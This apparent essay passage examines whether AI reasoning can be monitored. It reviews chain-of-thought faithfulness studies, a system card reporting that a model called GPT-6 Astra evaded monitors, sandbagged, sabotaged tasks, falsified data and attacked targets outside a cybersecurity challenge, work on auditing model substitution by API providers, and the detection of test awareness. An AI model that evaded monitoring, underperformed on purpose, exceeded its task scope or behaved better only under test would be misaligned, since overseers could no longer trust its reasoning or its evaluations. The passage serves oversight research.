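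A hint's influence can also be present before the explanation begins. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Probes run before the model had written any reasoning predicted this as well as a monitor that read the whole chain of thought, and probes run after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

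These experiments show a mismatch, usually an omission, but they don't establish an intent to mislead. A model that learned from human text how to explain answers may write the kind of argument people give, whether or not that argument affected its answer. DeepSeek-R1 tends to report harmful hints and leave out helpful ones. This looks selective, but it would also arise if training had rewarded the model for warning about bad information but not for crediting good information.

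### Reasoning that the task requires

The main reply to these results is that hint tests often use questions a model can answer without writing anything down. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a distinction by Emmons and colleagues between reasoning as rationalisation and reasoning as computation. A model that already knows a capital city can name it first and justify it later, but a model scheduling forty deliveries probably needs to write out intermediate steps, so someone reading them sees part of the actual work.

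Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the answer depends on the reasoning, but if the answer stays the same whatever the alteration, it probably doesn't. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carries information that a human reader wouldn't notice.

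Emmons and colleagues also argue that an overseer should care more about monitorability than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well someone reading the output can detect a particular kind of behaviour. An incomplete explanation may still contain enough to expose a theft.

This reply is convincing for long and difficult plans, but less so for the decision that matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent may need pages of reasoning to work out the terms of a deal but almost none to decide whether to honour them, so the written reasoning could be accurate about everything except the choice to defect.

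### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that evidence for faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. In the first, the model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Probes of its internal activity could detect whether its written analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. This result is weaker than it seems, because the probes were applied while the model was rereading its own analysis, and a classifier given only the text did about as well.

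A second test provided better evidence that the written step had some connection to the answer. The researchers removed the part of the model's internal activity that the probe associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing a random direction changed it in between 5 and 11. The difference is on the edge of statistical significance, so it gives only modest support.

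A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect, given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer. The jury's exact accuracy was 42%, below the 53% it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, it labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts agreed with each other far more often than the jury agreed with either.

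In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters in a string would make a program reserve too little memory, and all three jurors accepted the claim. It was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character. The jurors had all the information they needed to catch the error, so their failure to catch it is not evidence of whether the reasoning was faithful.

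The second study used hints from a supposed authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly separated the answers that changed from those that didn't. A rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning was useful. Seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remains unclear whether the stated reasoning was accurate.

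An agent that inspects its partner can fail to understand it because the partner left out some of its reasons or because the agent can't follow the reasons reported. Training the partner to report its reasons more accurately addresses only the first problem, and the second requires a better inspector.

### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there.

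OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, tried to work out something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or whether it had cheated on a coding problem. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. The monitor's score combined how often it caught the behaviour with how often it correctly found nothing, so it couldn't do well by flagging every case.

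| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra wrote shorter, sometimes empty, chains of thought. When both models reasoned at length, the gap largely closed in several tests, which fits the view that reasoning is more informative when a task draws out more of it. The gap remained in two tests, where a change in the question shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought read as if the model had reached them independently. Hint tests show the same kind of mismatch.

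Part of the improvement in the second row is real. In two tests, Astra's final answers mentioned the information that had influenced them more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Other gains came from errors by the monitor, or from Astra being worse at concealing things when OpenAI asked it to.

OpenAI also measured how often the models followed instructions about their own chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. An agent that can shape its reasoning on request could in principle shape it to suit whoever reads it, so this ability makes the displayed reasoning less trustworthy even if the agent never uses it that way.

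When OpenAI instructed Astra to escape detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without monitors noticing, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. Its success depended a good deal on the monitor. In one set of sabotage tasks, a specialised monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which suggests that the main danger is in tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

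Models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it could not reason in writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, suggested that the length of task models can complete under this restriction may have increased about tenfold. Stated reasoning is still informative when a task requires it, but fewer tasks require it as models become able to do more without it.

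Most of this is evidence of ability, because an experimenter who tells a model to hide something supplies the intent, as the instructions did in the open-source games. OpenAI also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its other tests. But Astra sometimes attempted to evade monitoring merely because it knew a monitor was present, which GPT-5.6 Sol didn't do. That is closer to an intent to mislead than anything the hint tests have found, although OpenAI says only that it happened in some cases.

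OpenAI hasn't fully explained the change. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what Astra wrote in its chain of thought, and quite confident that the network's design didn't cause the greater control. The control increased during reinforcement learning, along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, which could lead to models that reason in steps no human can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

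The same system card describes a case in which stated reasoning exposed bad conduct. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation, and in some runs it attacked targets outside the challenge. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra discussed the limits of the task in its chain of thought every time, and often went beyond them anyway. A partner who could read that text would have been warned. Outside parties seldom get to read it in full, and Li and colleagues point out that a provider's summary may remove doubts and reversals, or make the argument look more coherent than it was.

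### Whether a provider runs the model it advertises

A customer who pays for a language model over the internet usually receives only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several things the provider could serve in place of that model: a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family, a version with further training, or a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. The provider might do any of these without intending to deceive. For example, an engineer who compresses a model to save memory may think of it as the same model.

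The same problem arises with relays, services that pass a customer's requests on to another company's model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that fingerprints the advertised model and compares the relay's answers with that fingerprint. The experiments cover swaps within and between the Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, GPT and MiMo families. They also cover mixed routing, where the relay uses the advertised model for only some requests and the auditor has to estimate the share.

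Partial substitution is hard to detect because honest providers differ too. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that they set the model's randomness differently, penalise repetition to different degrees, and add default instructions, usually without telling anyone. An auditor who expects one exact pattern of answers will accuse honest providers, but allowing for all these differences may let a dishonest provider through.

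When *API-TAIL* calibrated rival tests to accept the same range of honest settings, those tests had no power to detect a provider that used the wrong model for 10% of its answers, even after 200 requests. An auditor who could recompute answers exactly would be virtually certain to find at least one of the roughly 20 substitutions, so the difficulty comes from having only the text.

*API-TAIL* distinguishes a substituted model from an honest change of settings. An honest change makes all the answers somewhat more probable or all somewhat less probable under the advertised model, whereas a substitute produces some answers that remain improbable however the auditor adjusts for the settings. The auditor counts those answers and compares the count with the number expected under honest settings.

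For example, suppose that 1% of honest answers are still surprising after the adjustment, compared with 40% of the substitute's. An honest provider would produce about 2 surprising answers in 200. A provider that substitutes 10% of its answers would produce about 10, of which 8 come from the substitute. This difference would be easy to miss in an average over all 200 answers, but easy to see in the count of surprising ones. A substitute that closely resembles the advertised model would produce fewer surprising answers and be harder to catch.

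Controlled experiments measure how well an audit detects substitutions that the researchers made themselves, so they don't show how often providers make them. Even if a real provider failed an audit, that would establish only a mismatch. To show intent, an investigator would need further evidence, such as the provider serving the advertised model to suspected auditors and a cheaper one to everybody else. Methods that prove which model ran would avoid much of this guesswork, but they require the provider's cooperation.

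### Whether conduct under test matches conduct in use

A mimic that cooperates only when tested has to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can do this. The models read 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of genuine use, and answered questions about where each came from.

The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen genuine conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. In an earlier benchmark, Needham and colleagues (2025) found results of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents carrying out tasks.

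An illustration shows what such scores would mean for a mimic. Suppose an agent defects only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, and sets its standard of confidence so that it defects in 1% of tests. It then has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without a single defection. If its scores for tests and for genuine encounters follow bell curves of equal width, it can defect this often in genuine encounters:

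| AUROC | Defections in tests | Defections in genuine encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.76 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.89 | 1% | 28% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 50% |

The theorem on undetectable deviations assumes that the test record doesn't change, and an agent that recognizes tests imperfectly can't quite achieve that. But it could fail much more often in use than in testing, where its few failures would be easy to overlook.

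The scores may exaggerate what an agent would notice unprompted. The researchers asked each model directly, using questions chosen to bring out its best performance. They treat the result as an upper limit, which assumes that the models answered honestly. Coding sessions were also more common among the genuine transcripts, and short questions were more common among the tests, so a model could do fairly well by recognising the type of task. Every model judged transcripts written by Claude models to be more like genuine use, and the writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores.

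Recognising a test is different from acting on it. Models sometimes bring up the possibility themselves. *EvalDetectBench* cites a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs designed to detect scheming. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published rates from Apollo and from its own simulation of employees' programming work:

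| Setting | Model | Share of samples that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated programming work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated programming work | Astra | 9.6% |
| The original programming work | Several models | 0.76% |

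In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often mentioned being tested and Apollo had little time.

OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain the improvement it saw in the programming simulation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a possible test. This is useful evidence that the improvement isn't just Astra behaving better when it suspects a test. The check can't rule out awareness that the model never wrote down. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware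 of being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model's record look worse than its behavior outside tests would be. In AISI's cybersecurity simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for good reasons. If it attacks only when it correctly judges the targets to be fake, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI was cautious about this excuse because, in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before going out of bounds.

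The strongest evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change that awareness. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, and found that safety-relevant behaviour shifted as a result. Test results can therefore misrepresent how a model behaves in use, and test recognition is a known cause. It is harder to establish whether a model exploits the difference to win trust, because a model that has learned to be more careful in test-like situations would produce the same results without that aim.

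### An experiment on forging and checking

Little of this evidence bears on what agents in the forging model give up to forge a display or to check one. In the open-source games, an agent couldn't show false code at all. In OpenAI's tests, the monitor examined every sample and gave up nothing to do so, and in the hint tests, no partner stood to lose by believing the explanation. A direct test would let agents give up some of their payoff to forge a display, and let their partners give up some of theirs to check it.

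Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games could test the forging model with a modest change. An agent could buy the right to show one program and run another, and its opponent could buy an inspection that usually exposes the switch. If the model is right, making inspection cheaper should reduce the share of mimics, while making forgery more expensive should barely change that share until the price is high enough to eliminate mimics. If mimics instead became steadily rarer as the price of forgery rose, the model would be wrong about how honest agents adjust their inspections.

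The experiment should also include agents whose instructions mention only their score and don't suggest deception. If those agents bought forgeries, that would be much better evidence of an intent to mislead than the present studies provide.
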